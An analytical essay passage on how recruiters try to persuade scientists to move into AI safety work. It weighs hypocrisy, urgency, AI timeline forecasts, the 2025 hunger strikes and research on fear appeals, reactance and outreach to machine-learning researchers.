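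Whether the engineer may reproach Ines depends on whether he applies his own principle to himself. If he believes that everybody should do whatever most reduces the risk of AI killing everyone, and honestly thinks he is doing that at his company, he may be mistaken but he isn't a hypocrite. He then has to let Ines reason the same way, and she may think she does the most good by staying in robotics and building machines that stop. If he instead believes that nobody should build these systems, yet goes on building them, then the more certain he is of the danger, the harder his own conduct is to defend, and stressing the stakes in his letter only draws attention to that.

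He can still warn Ines, tell her who pays him and ask for her help. He probably also knows things about his company's mistakes that no outsider could tell her, and she may find those more useful than his opinion of her career. But before he tells her that it's wrong to stay in grasping, he owes her an explanation of why it isn't wrong for him to stay at his company.

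## Whether short timelines justify pressing for a quick decision

Suppose Ines writes back that she finds the argument worrying and would like a few weeks to think it over. The recruiter answers that there's no time, because people who follow AI closely think next year may be too late. This answer confuses the urgency of a problem with the urgency of a decision. A problem is urgent if it will get much worse, or become impossible to solve, unless somebody acts soon. A decision is urgent if the person making it will lose something important by taking longer.

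An urgent problem doesn't always require a quick decision from each person who could help. A town may have only one winter to raise its flood defences, but whether a particular engineer must commit tonight depends on things like when the digging starts and whether anyone else can do the job. A decision can also be urgent when no problem is, for example when the last place on a medieval music course may be gone by midnight.

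Urgency usually makes delay more harmful, but it makes mistakes more harmful too. Somebody who works for a year in the wrong job when only three years remain has lost a third of the time. If the recruiter convinces Ines that time is short, she has a reason not to waste it, either by dithering or by rushing into the wrong job. To judge which is the bigger danger, she needs some idea of how much time is left and what a few weeks' thought would change.

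### Next year or 2050

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

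The slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published on 2 June 2026 and based on a survey that ended on 11 May. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they did, expected this to happen in 2050.

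Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a superhuman researcher inside one company could appear years before a general system that anyone can buy. But AI that automates all white-collar work is close to the institute's AGI, and forecasts for the two still differ widely. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, which is about 20% overall. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of something similar before 2028 at 35% or more. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers in the October Cybernews poll said that AGI, on a looser definition, already exists.

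Both forecasts have weaknesses. The early date depends heavily on one report. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI systems help with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI then published fuller data showing only a small speed-up in its own progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on benchmark tests with records of real work inside the companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmarks imply that AI systems can do tasks 33 times longer than those they actually manage at OpenAI. A tenfold gap wouldn't have been surprising, because the benchmarks measure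 a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist can be much quicker.

The late date may already be outdated. The institute's median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. He found that experts had predicted progress that was too slow, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on world events, had predicted even slower progress. Company leaders had predicted slightly too much progress. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people to take up careers like the one the recruiter is offering,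 but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

Forecasters also revise their timelines faster than most people change careers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks how the people behind the November forecast moved their dates later during 2025 and sooner in 2026. In August their group, the AI Futures Project, reported that its dates had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. The group was right to change its forecast when the evidence changed, but a doctorate takes longer than any of these forecasts has lasted.

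### When a recruiter treats one forecast as settled

A recruiter who says "in three years it'll all be decided" leaves out that other informed people expect to wait decades, and that the fast forecast assumes nobody slows development down, though many people in AI safety are trying to do so. Lifland and colleagues also say that there may be errors in their modelling, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion. Such warnings tend to get lost as a forecast passes from person to person. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI takes off in 2027. Seven months later they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later.

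A recruiter who does this also risks everybody else's credibility. If 2029 comes and the event that made Ines leave grasping research hasn't happened, she may conclude that the danger was imaginary, when only the date was wrong. Her supervisor would make an equally bad mistake if he told her that experts expect AGI in 2050 and she can forget about it until she has a professorship. He would be treating the middle of a very wide range as a fact, and the middle half of the institute's range begins in 2039.

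The recruiter can still take sides, and could write something like this:

> The forecasters I trust most think AI will probably be better than human researchers at AI research next year, unless somebody slows it down. They moved to that date only this month, and they say they may have made mistakes. This spring, a big panel of experts expected AI to be able to do any desk job around 2050. I lean towards the early date, but I want you to have a plan that works either way.

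In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a superhuman researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not. In thezvi's view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

### What two weeks of thought cost

Suppose the recruiter is right that three years remain. If Ines takes two weeks to think and so starts work two weeks later, she loses about 1.3% of that time. Suppose also that there's a 60% chance the job suits her if she decides today, and that two weeks of reading and asking around would raise this to 65%. Her expected contribution would then rise by about 8%, or about 7% after subtracting the lost fortnight, so she should wait.

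These chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that every week is equally valuable and that a job that doesn't suit her is worthless. But it shows the effect of changing the time left. The table multiplies the weeks left after she decides by the chance that the job suits her.

| Time left | Useful weeks if she decides today | Useful weeks if she thinks for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 | 7.2 |
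| 6 months | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 3 years | 93.6 | 100.1 |
| 24 years, to 2050 | 749 | 810 |

If less than six months were left, a scientist being recruited should decide today. Some serious people fear that the time is that short. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. The magazine describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about extinction.

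Ines may not know which row applies to her, in which case the sizes of the two possible mistakes matter. She loses about two thirds of a useful week by waiting if three months remain, and six and a half useful weeks by rushing if three years remain. Rushing is the better choice only if she is more than 90% sure that just three months remain.

The recruiter could reasonably object that weeks aren't equally valuable, because one more person's help may matter far more just before a catastrophe. If a useful week counted ten times as much in the three-month case, a 50% chance of that case would justify rushing. But a roboticist probably needs several months to learn a new field, so if only three months remain, she won't achieve much whether or not she rushes. The objection is stronger when the recruiter is writing to a security engineer who could help contain a dangerous system tomorrow.

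Waiting can also be the worse choice when plenty of time remains, for example when a deadline is real. Suppose three years remain and the fellowship will give Ines's place to somebody else unless she answers by tomorrow night. Waiting then delays her until the next intake. If that's more than 12 weeks away, she does better to accept now, even with the lower chance that the job suits her. So the recruiter should tell her when the next intake is, and whether anybody has asked for an extension. When an organisation gives a doctoral student one day to answer, it has usually chosen that deadline or written to her too late.

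Another case is when Ines would accept the job whatever she read, so the two weeks would be wasted. But even a small benefit would justify them. With three years left, raising the chance of a good fit from 60% to 61% is enough. A third case is a job in which a poor fit hardly matters. If Ines would be more than about three quarters as useful in a post that doesn't suit her as in one that does, she should start without deliberating further.

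The calculation can also overstate the loss from waiting, because deciding two weeks later often doesn't mean starting two weeks later. If the fellowship starts in January and she has until Christmas to answer, taking two more weeks to think won't delay her work, though it will leave the organisers uncertain for longer.

Time to think is useful partly because a scientist may discover that she shouldn't take the job. A recruiter who counts acceptances will see that as a failure, and will find that deadlines work very well because some people accept who would have declined two weeks later. But the job is often a mistake for those people.

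### Steps that Ines can undo

The table assumes that Ines can never undo a wrong choice, but she can undo some choices quickly. If two weeks of thought cut the chance of a mistake by five percentage points, they save her, on average, 5% of the weeks she would lose by making it. The two weeks are therefore worth it only if she would lose more than 40 weeks to the mistake.

If she joins a reading group and finds it dull, she has lost a few evenings. A side project on getting grippers to stop when told might take a month of Saturdays. She doesn't need two weeks to decide on either, and a recruiter who suggests she start on Thursday is giving good advice. Trying the work will probably teach her more about whether it suits her than two weeks of private worry would, since it's hard to know whether you like a kind of research until you've done the tedious parts.

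Leaving a doctorate in its third year is harder to undo. If the move goes badly, she may have to start again and lose three years, so even eight weeks of thought would be about worth it for the same small improvement in her chances. She could also ask her university for a leave of absence, which would make leaving easier to reverse.

Lifland and colleagues made a similar judgment when they published their forecast quickly "given the urgency of the topic", admitted that it might contain errors and asked readers to correct them. This was reasonable because they can correct a blog post the next morning. Ines can't reverse a resignation that easily, even if the post led her to resign.

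A small step is a small commitment only if she can back out without consequences. If the recruiter plans to use the reading group to get her to sign a pledge, and then the pledge to get her to leave grasping research, each step will feel like something she has already agreed to.

Ines would bear most of the risk of a rushed move, since the recruiter would still have a job if the forecast turned out to be wrong. She might lose her stipend, her supervisor's support, and perhaps her right to stay in the country if her visa depends on her studies. She might also have to move to London or San Francisco, away from the people who would help her if the move went badly.

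The recruiter's organisation could share the risk. If it believes the next three years matter enough for Ines to abandon her degree, it could offer her a three-year contract. With a three-month contract, it would be asking her to risk more on its forecast than it risks itself.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In September 2025, three men stopped eating outside two AI companies. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began his strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 1 September, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real," and called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and help repair the harm already done.

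On the first day he left a letter with the security guard asking to meet Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Like Reichstadter, Trazzi asked managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. He also made a narrower request, that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, say publicly that it would halt the development of its most advanced models if all the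 other major companies agreed to do the same.

Trazzi stopped after about a week, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. By mid-month, Reichstadter had fasted for two weeks and Sheremet for about one, and both intended to continue. Neither company responded at first, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, and Anthropic had made no public response two weeks into Reichstadter's fast.

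Reichstadter's hunger strike gives an employee no new reason to think that AI is dangerous, because it doesn't change the danger. His best argument was that Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits the technology puts lives at risk, but that was equally true in August, before the strike. The fast gives people a different kind of reason to act, because a man is suffering and somebody could end it. That is a good reason for Amodei to meet him for half an hour, but a poor reason to halt a research programme, since someone fasting for faster AI would create the same reason to give in.

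The fast is better as evidence of sincerity. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is a pose or a sales pitch, but that hardly explains why a man would go two weeks without food in front of an office, even allowing for the publicity. Most of the staff's doubts were probably not about sincerity, though. Someone at Anthropic may believe that Reichstadter means every word and still think that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would carry on. Reichstadter had also fasted for 14 days in 2022 to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. This makes his sincerity even clearer, but it suggests that he is readier than most people to go on hunger strike, so the fast is weaker evidence about AI than it would be if it were his first.

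Reichstadter's hunger strike is also pressure, and it is strong because it adds a deadline that the question of AI's future doesn't have. Nobody at Anthropic had to settle that question by the end of September, but somebody had to do something about Reichstadter before he starved. The recruiter's "tomorrow night" works in much the same way, except that Reichstadter's deadline was real, everybody could see where it came from, and he was the one who would suffer if it passed.

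Whether this pressure is fair depends on who feels it. Amodei could have granted the meeting, and he runs a company that, by his own account, exposes other people to a risk they haven't agreed to. People have long thought it acceptable to press the powerful in such cases, and Trazzi's request to Hassabis was modest enough that refusing it would have required some explanation. A junior engineer who passed the folding chair every morning couldn't grant any of the demands. Reichstadter told Sheremet the story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." This makes agreement a test of character, which an engineer who had thought hard about the risk and decided to stay would fail.

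Ines has even less to answer for, because she isn't endangering anybody with her grippers. So even people who admire the strikes can't use them to defend pressing her for an answer by tomorrow night. Trazzi evidently still believed in the emergency when he took his doctors' advice and ended his fast, since he said that the movement would continue.

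## How experts respond to moral appeals

Somebody who sends Ines the letter about her niece presumably expects it to work better than the honest one, but nobody seems to have tested that on scientists. The evidence on how AI researchers react to talk of extinction comes from a pilot study with about 28 participants, a series of interviews, a doctoral student's recollections, a survey that included a small experiment, and the records of a non-profit that has since closed. Much of it dates from 2022, when more researchers thought the whole subject was science fiction. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening or bossy messages, but mostly on topics such as smoking and vaccines.

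### Eight introductions and 28 readers

In the pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns asked each participant to rate all eight introductions, about three and a half hours of reading and video. The final ranking was quite different from the recommended order, and some adjacent introductions were nearly tied.

| Order | Piece | Final place |
|---|---|---|
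| 1–2 | Stuart Russell, an AI professor, summarising the worry | 5th |
| 1–2 | Sam Bowman on why more language researchers should engage with AI safety | 3rd |
| 3 | Jacob Steinhardt on different ways of thinking about future AI | 1st |
| 4 | Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8th |
| 5 | Ajeya Cotra on how AI systems could end up with the wrong aims | 7th |
| 6 | Paul Christiano on the main research directions | 6th |
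| 7 | Gates on what AI researchers think about all this | 2nd |
| 8 | John Schulman on common misconceptions | 4th |

The three least popular pieces came in a row, right after the most popular one. Tiredness can't fully explain this, because people liked the last two pieces. But Carlsmith's piece may have seemed worse because it followed Steinhardt's, and Cotra's because it followed Carlsmith's. Gates and Burns could have tested this by shuffling the order.

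The gaps near the top were small. On average, participants rated how much they liked Steinhardt's piece at 5.7 out of seven and Gates's at 5.4, and a reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 29% of the time. Participants could see the names, so they may also have noticed that Gates, whose piece ranked second, was one of the people surveying them.

In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to get less philosophy and speculation and more evidence. Some disliked the emphasis on fear or the focus on extinction. Carlsmith's talk was open to several of these complaints, so it's hard to tell which mattered. A technical talk about extinction by a machine learning researcher might have done well, but Christiano's overview was fairly technical and still came sixth.

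None of the eight pieces was much like the letters to Ines. The closest was Bowman's, which tells people in his own field that more of them should engage with AI safety, and it ranked third. So at least one mild "should" from a colleague didn't put these readers off. This is only one piece and 28 people, but it's some evidence against the idea that researchers can't stand anyone mentioning their responsibilities.

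Ratings of how much people liked a piece also don't measure whether they believed it. Someone can enjoy a talk and think it's wrong, or hate one and still worry about what it said. Gates and Burns hadn't measured how far each piece shifted people's views on existential risk, and a reader suggested asking about that.

### Conversations that changed minds more often than work

Gates also held long one-to-one interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, all but five of them chosen from people who had submitted work to leading conferences. Gates asked for the researchers' opinions instead of offering opinions as a recruiter would. The interviewees disagreed with one another about whether highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and about whether such systems would have an incentive to stop people switching them off.

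Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those figures are high for a single conversation, but they are weak evidence of its effect. Gates had no comparison group, and AI was improving quickly that year, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. People also tend to be polite to an interviewer they liked. A lasting effect needn't be in the direction Gates hoped for, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper.

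In the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, particularly the frustrated ones. More convincingly, nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AI with human-level general abilities would never arrive also gave a date for it, so some of them apparently worked out an opinion while they were talking.

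Gates asked 55 people whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific question to work on or some incentive. Most of the others said alignment wasn't their problem because they had other skills and priorities, or that they would want to see the danger in present systems before considering it. Many also assumed that governments, companies or society were already dealing with it.

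Ines's answer, "it's not my problem," depends largely on a factual belief that somebody else is dealing with it. Instead of telling her that it is her problem, a recruiter can reply with facts about how many people work on safety and how much money they have. She can check those facts, and the recruiter can state them without accusing her of anything.

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, including short chats, poster sessions and talks, that Hobbhahn had as a master's and doctoral student in Germany. Most were with doctoral students. People were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they took him less seriously when he began with extinction. Some thought he was attempting a Pascal's mugging or trying to look important.

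He thinks they reacted this way because they couldn't see how AI would lead to extinction. He reacts the same way when somebody claims that fertiliser will end civilisation, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. If he's right, a recruiter can address the problem by explaining the steps that lead from a familiar chatbot to the end of the world, but not by describing the end of the world in sadder terms.

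Hobbhahn didn't avoid extinction altogether. In the comments he explains that many of the conversations reached it after half an hour or so, and that his advice is only not to start there. He also found that "there are plausible arguments, but even experts are highly uncertain" persuaded people better than "We're all gonna die". That is convenient for a recruiter who wants to be candid, since the more persuasive version is also the more accurate one. (Whether a recruiter may leave extinction out is a question about honesty, and no success rate can answer it.)

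One commenter suggested being blunter with academics who worry about their careers and telling them that 2040 is "unlikely to be a real year", so they should stop making 20-year plans. Hobbhahn replied that most people would think you were crazy, and that even most people who work on alignment are fairly confident there will be a 2040. Short AI timelines are more respectable now than in 2022, so academics might take the remark more seriously today.

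Even people who agreed that the problem was serious, and knew they could help, rarely changed what they did. Academics have to publish, and Hobbhahn thinks that asking a doctoral student to drop her topic for alignment isn't reasonable from her point of view. Some people preferred to describe their existing research as safety research, which he admits having done himself. He had the most success when he suggested work close to the person's current research. For example, someone who trains AI systems by rewarding them could work on designing better rewards.

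Over time he stopped trying to convince people. When he tried, he treated his belief as correct and paid less attention to criticism, and most conversations felt like failures because hardly anybody changes their life after one chat. He listened better when he set out to explain why some people worry about AI. He thinks listeners also felt freer to draw their own conclusions, whereas someone visibly trying to convince them can seem like a dishonest salesman.

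This account is one man's memory of conversations that nobody recorded or counted. Over time his pitch improved, he became more senior, and AI got better, and he acknowledges that he can't tell which of these made the later conversations easier. Professors were the most dismissive, but he had spoken to only a handful. They may have been protecting their status, or they may have seen more AI fads collapse than he had, and some perhaps didn't enjoy hearing it from a student. He knows of people who went into AI safety because of these conversations. In a later comment, after he had moved on to talking to lawmakers, journalists and campaigners, he guessed that more people were acting on what he told them, but "probably still less than 1 in 10".

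### Calls with senior researchers, 2023 to 2025

The newest figures come from Arkose, a non-profit that held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of the professionals had only one. The calls began with an introduction to existential and catastrophic risks from AI, then moved to research related to the professionals' expertise, and to specific jobs, grants and courses.

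About half (52%) of the people Arkose spoke to gave feedback straight after their call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That makes roughly 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, if none of those who gave no feedback would have agreed. Arkose had no comparison group, and its callers were unusual, since only 2.3% of the professionals it contacted responded and those who booked a call presumably already had some interest. "Accelerated" can also describe a small change. In an earlier appeal for funds, Arkose wrote that bringing a senior researcher's involvement forward by one to three months would be a great outcome.

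The people on these calls heard about extinction early on, and most of those who gave feedback were glad of the call. Hobbhahn's experience was different, possibly because of the year, the self-selected audience, or the fact that Arkose immediately had something for people to do. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes, it cited privacy and posted a chart of what people reported six months later. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. It got very little feedback from funders, but guessed that one of their worries might have been that clumsy outreach would put senior people off.

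### Whether knowing more makes people worry more

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers. More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

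Field asked experts how familiar they were with certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any aim gives a system reason to avoid correction. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Experts who knew the ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

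Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. This would encourage recruiters, but it goes further than his data. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than reading leading them to worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the vocabulary and are worried, which would produce some correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

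Field also ran the only randomised experiment covered here in which experts read different kinds of warning. He assigned each participant one of four short texts: Russell's summary of the worry, which was also one of Gates and Burns's eight; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI; a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

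Concern rose slightly overall, but the increase could have been due to chance, and Field found no significant differences between the four texts. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible. Asked what was most problematic about their reading, one participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

The experiment was too small to show that emotional writing doesn't work on experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of around 0.85 standard deviations or more, though measuring people's views beforehand lowers that somewhat. Persuasive messages hardly ever have effects that large. The experiment does make it unlikely that one frightening page turns sceptics into worriers, as some recruiters may have hoped. But it can't distinguish a text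 that helps a little from one that does nothing, and Field asked only about opinions, minutes after the reading.

### Fear

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that emphasise the harm that will come to people who don't follow their advice, since the 1950s. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles with 27,372 participants. On average, a frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none, so the typical person in the frightened group ended up ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Fear worked better when the message stressed that the harm was severe and the reader personally at risk, and when it asked for something people do once, like getting vaccinated, rather than something they have to keep doing, like exercising. The paper found no circumstances in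 which fear appeals backfired.

Ines's decision differs from a tetanus jab in most of these respects. She'd resign once, but then she'd have to work on safety every day for years. The harm would come to everybody, and switching would make almost no difference to her own chance of escaping it, whereas smokers who quit protect their own lungs.

In a 1965 study, Powell threatened men with harm to themselves, their families or the nation. Threats to the family moved their attitudes strongly in the direction he wanted (0.84), threats to the nation had no effect, and threats to the men themselves moved their attitudes the other way (−0.52). But each figure rests on 28 men or fewer, and with 248 samples to choose from, a striking result is easy to find.

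People who write manipulative letters usually hope that fear will make up for weak arguments, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In one 2001 experiment, Meijnders and colleagues found that fear helped when the arguments were strong and, if anything, hurt when they were weak. In another experiment that year, fear helped about equally in both cases. Each of the four comparisons involved 40 to 54 people, too few to settle the question.

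Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to see what else a frightening message should contain. Fear worked better when the message also told people that the recommended action would remove the danger, as in a leaflet that calls the vaccine the best single protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

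This is awkward for recruiters because they don't know whether the recommended action works. Telling a scientist "You could make a real difference to whether your niece grows up" would probably make the fear more persuasive, but nobody has the evidence to support that claim. A recruiter who applies the research on fear uncritically will end up overstating the least supported estimate in the argument, which is how much the scientist's work would help.

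Bigsby and Albarracín also found that messages casting doubt on the recommended action didn't do measurably worse than messages that left the subject out. So a recruiter may lose little by admitting that Ines's contribution could be close to nothing, though failing to detect a loss is weaker evidence than finding there was none.

Specialists still argue about whether fear changes what people do or only what they say they'll do. In 2013 Peters and colleagues analysed only experiments that measured behaviour and found an average effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which could be due to chance. In 2018 some of the same researchers argued that no good data show an effect on behaviour, and that fear makes people defensive when they doubt they can act. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies* that fear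 does change behaviour, at least in the laboratory.

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, in which fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart with or without a frightening section, and the same proportion of each group got the tetanus jab. If people's intentions are such an uncertain guide to whether they'll get a jab, which takes an afternoon at most, a recruiter shouldn't infer much about career changes from how frightened someone looks. Hobbhahn found the same gap between intention and action among people who weren't frightened at all.

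### Obligation

Reactance is the resistance people feel when somebody seems to be taking away their freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires* treats attempted persuasion itself as a threat to that freedom. It also reports that, after years of expensive climate campaigns, 81% of the Swiss say they would pay more for local and seasonal food to cut emissions, but only 40% would give up their car. Giving up a doctorate to work on AI safety is presumably more like giving up a car than paying more for food.

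Commands increase reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that controlling language raised anger, with a correlation of 0.21, and that angry people were less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much controlling language reduces persuasion through anger, about −0.05, so telling people "you must" reliably annoys them but makes the message only slightly less persuasive. Whether a message described a gain or a loss made no detectable difference to reactance, so this evidence doesn't suggest that recruiters provoke reactance in scientists just by saying plainly that billions might die.

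Averages like these hide a good deal of variation. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, covering 10,658 people. The results mostly fitted the theory but varied significantly between studies, and the size of the effect depended on participants' age and sex and on the type of sample. According to PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the analysis left out messages about helping others, such as appeals for organ donors, because people's motives there might be different. Ines gets this kind of message. People may resent orders less when somebody else's life is at stake, or they may resent them more because refusing makes them look selfish.

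*Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a paper on organ donation, describes a few earlier experiments in which forceful appeals made people feel their freedom was threatened, and so provoked reactance. But the wording was extreme. In one experiment, the message began "Stop the denial!" and went on to say what a reasonable person would do. Few campaigns would use language that forceful, though "Could you live with that?" comes close.

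Phrases like "you must" and "you have to" tend to make people feel more threatened, while phrases like "you may" and "consider" tend to make them feel less threatened. If this carries over to recruiting scientists, there is a practical reason as well as a moral one to tell a robotics researcher "this may be the most useful thing you could do" rather than "it would be wrong to stay in grasping." The practical reason is the weaker one because the average effect is small.

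People who promote charitable giving have long had a similar debate over whether to call giving a duty, as Singer does, or an exciting opportunity to do good. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), by Matthew Lindauer, Singer and colleagues, tested a closely related question. Some participants read a version of Singer's argument about the drowning child, while others saw a photograph of a single child in need, which fundraisers know to be effective. Both appeals raised donations, with no significant difference between them, and combining them did no better than using either one alone.

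This trial is the closest we have to a test of the duty letter against the letter about the niece, and the argument did about as well as the picture. But it tested small donations from the public, and it compared an argument that giving is a duty with a picture, so it doesn't show whether "opportunity" would have beaten "duty". People who give a few dollars also don't have to explain the decision to a supervisor, as a scientist changing fields might.

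The message that everyone in the reading group has signed is distantly related, too, to messages telling people that climate scientists agree. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments on those messages, with 19,200 participants, to find out how much possible reactance among conservatives mattered. The average effect on attitudes was small but positive. A recruiter can't honestly use the same method, because AI researchers don't agree the way climate scientists do. Surveys show only that about half of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, and nobody has run a comparable set of experiments on a message like that.

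### Whether speaking out costs a scientist credibility

A scientist who believes the recruiter may still hesitate to speak up because she fears that colleagues will stop trusting her results. John Kotcher and colleagues tested a version of this worry in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of their American participants one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. His credibility was about equally high for five of the statements, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general didn't change.

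Floyd Zhang found a more negative effect in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Trump supporters who learned that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' responses hardly changed. People seem to tolerate advocacy until a scientist backs something they dislike. A roboticist who says in public that AI might kill everyone could therefore lose credibility with the people she most needs to persuade, those who think the idea is nonsense.

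Both experiments tested the public, but Ines would be judged by other scientists, who may have stricter ideas about what a scientist should say. The only clues about how scientists respond come from the small AI studies. Russell argues openly for concern, and Field's participants found him the most plausible of the four authors they read. Bowman did well with Gates and Burns's participants. Perhaps a respected colleague can make the case without losing much standing. A doctoral student can't assume the same, since the people Hobbhahn spoke to suspected him of showing off.

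### The experiment nobody has run

No one appears to have randomly assigned scientists to hear either a moral or a technical appeal and then counted how many changed careers. Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose that 1% of people who hear a technical appeal would move into AI safety, and that a moral appeal would double this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 people in each group. At the pace of Arkose's calls, reaching that many people would take more than 20 years.

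Testing invitations would be much quicker. Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% of them responded. If it had sent half of them a technical invitation and half a moral one, it would have needed to write to about 16,500 people to detect a rise from 2.3% to 3%, which would have taken between eight and 19 months at its usual pace. The test would have measured replies rather than careers, but it would have provided the first solid evidence on how researchers react to being told that they ought to help.

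A proper trial would have to follow people for years, because a six-month trial would count someone who responded out of guilt and left after a year as a success. Besides counting who moved into AI safety, it should record who stayed, whose work other researchers found useful, and who stopped opening the recruiter's emails.

An ethics committee would probably object to randomly assigning people to a letter that may manipulate them, but the experiment can leave out the niece. It could compare letters that a decent person might send, such as "You ought to work on this", "You could work on this" and "Here is the problem, would you like the data?" Recruiters already choose between these every week without knowing which one works.

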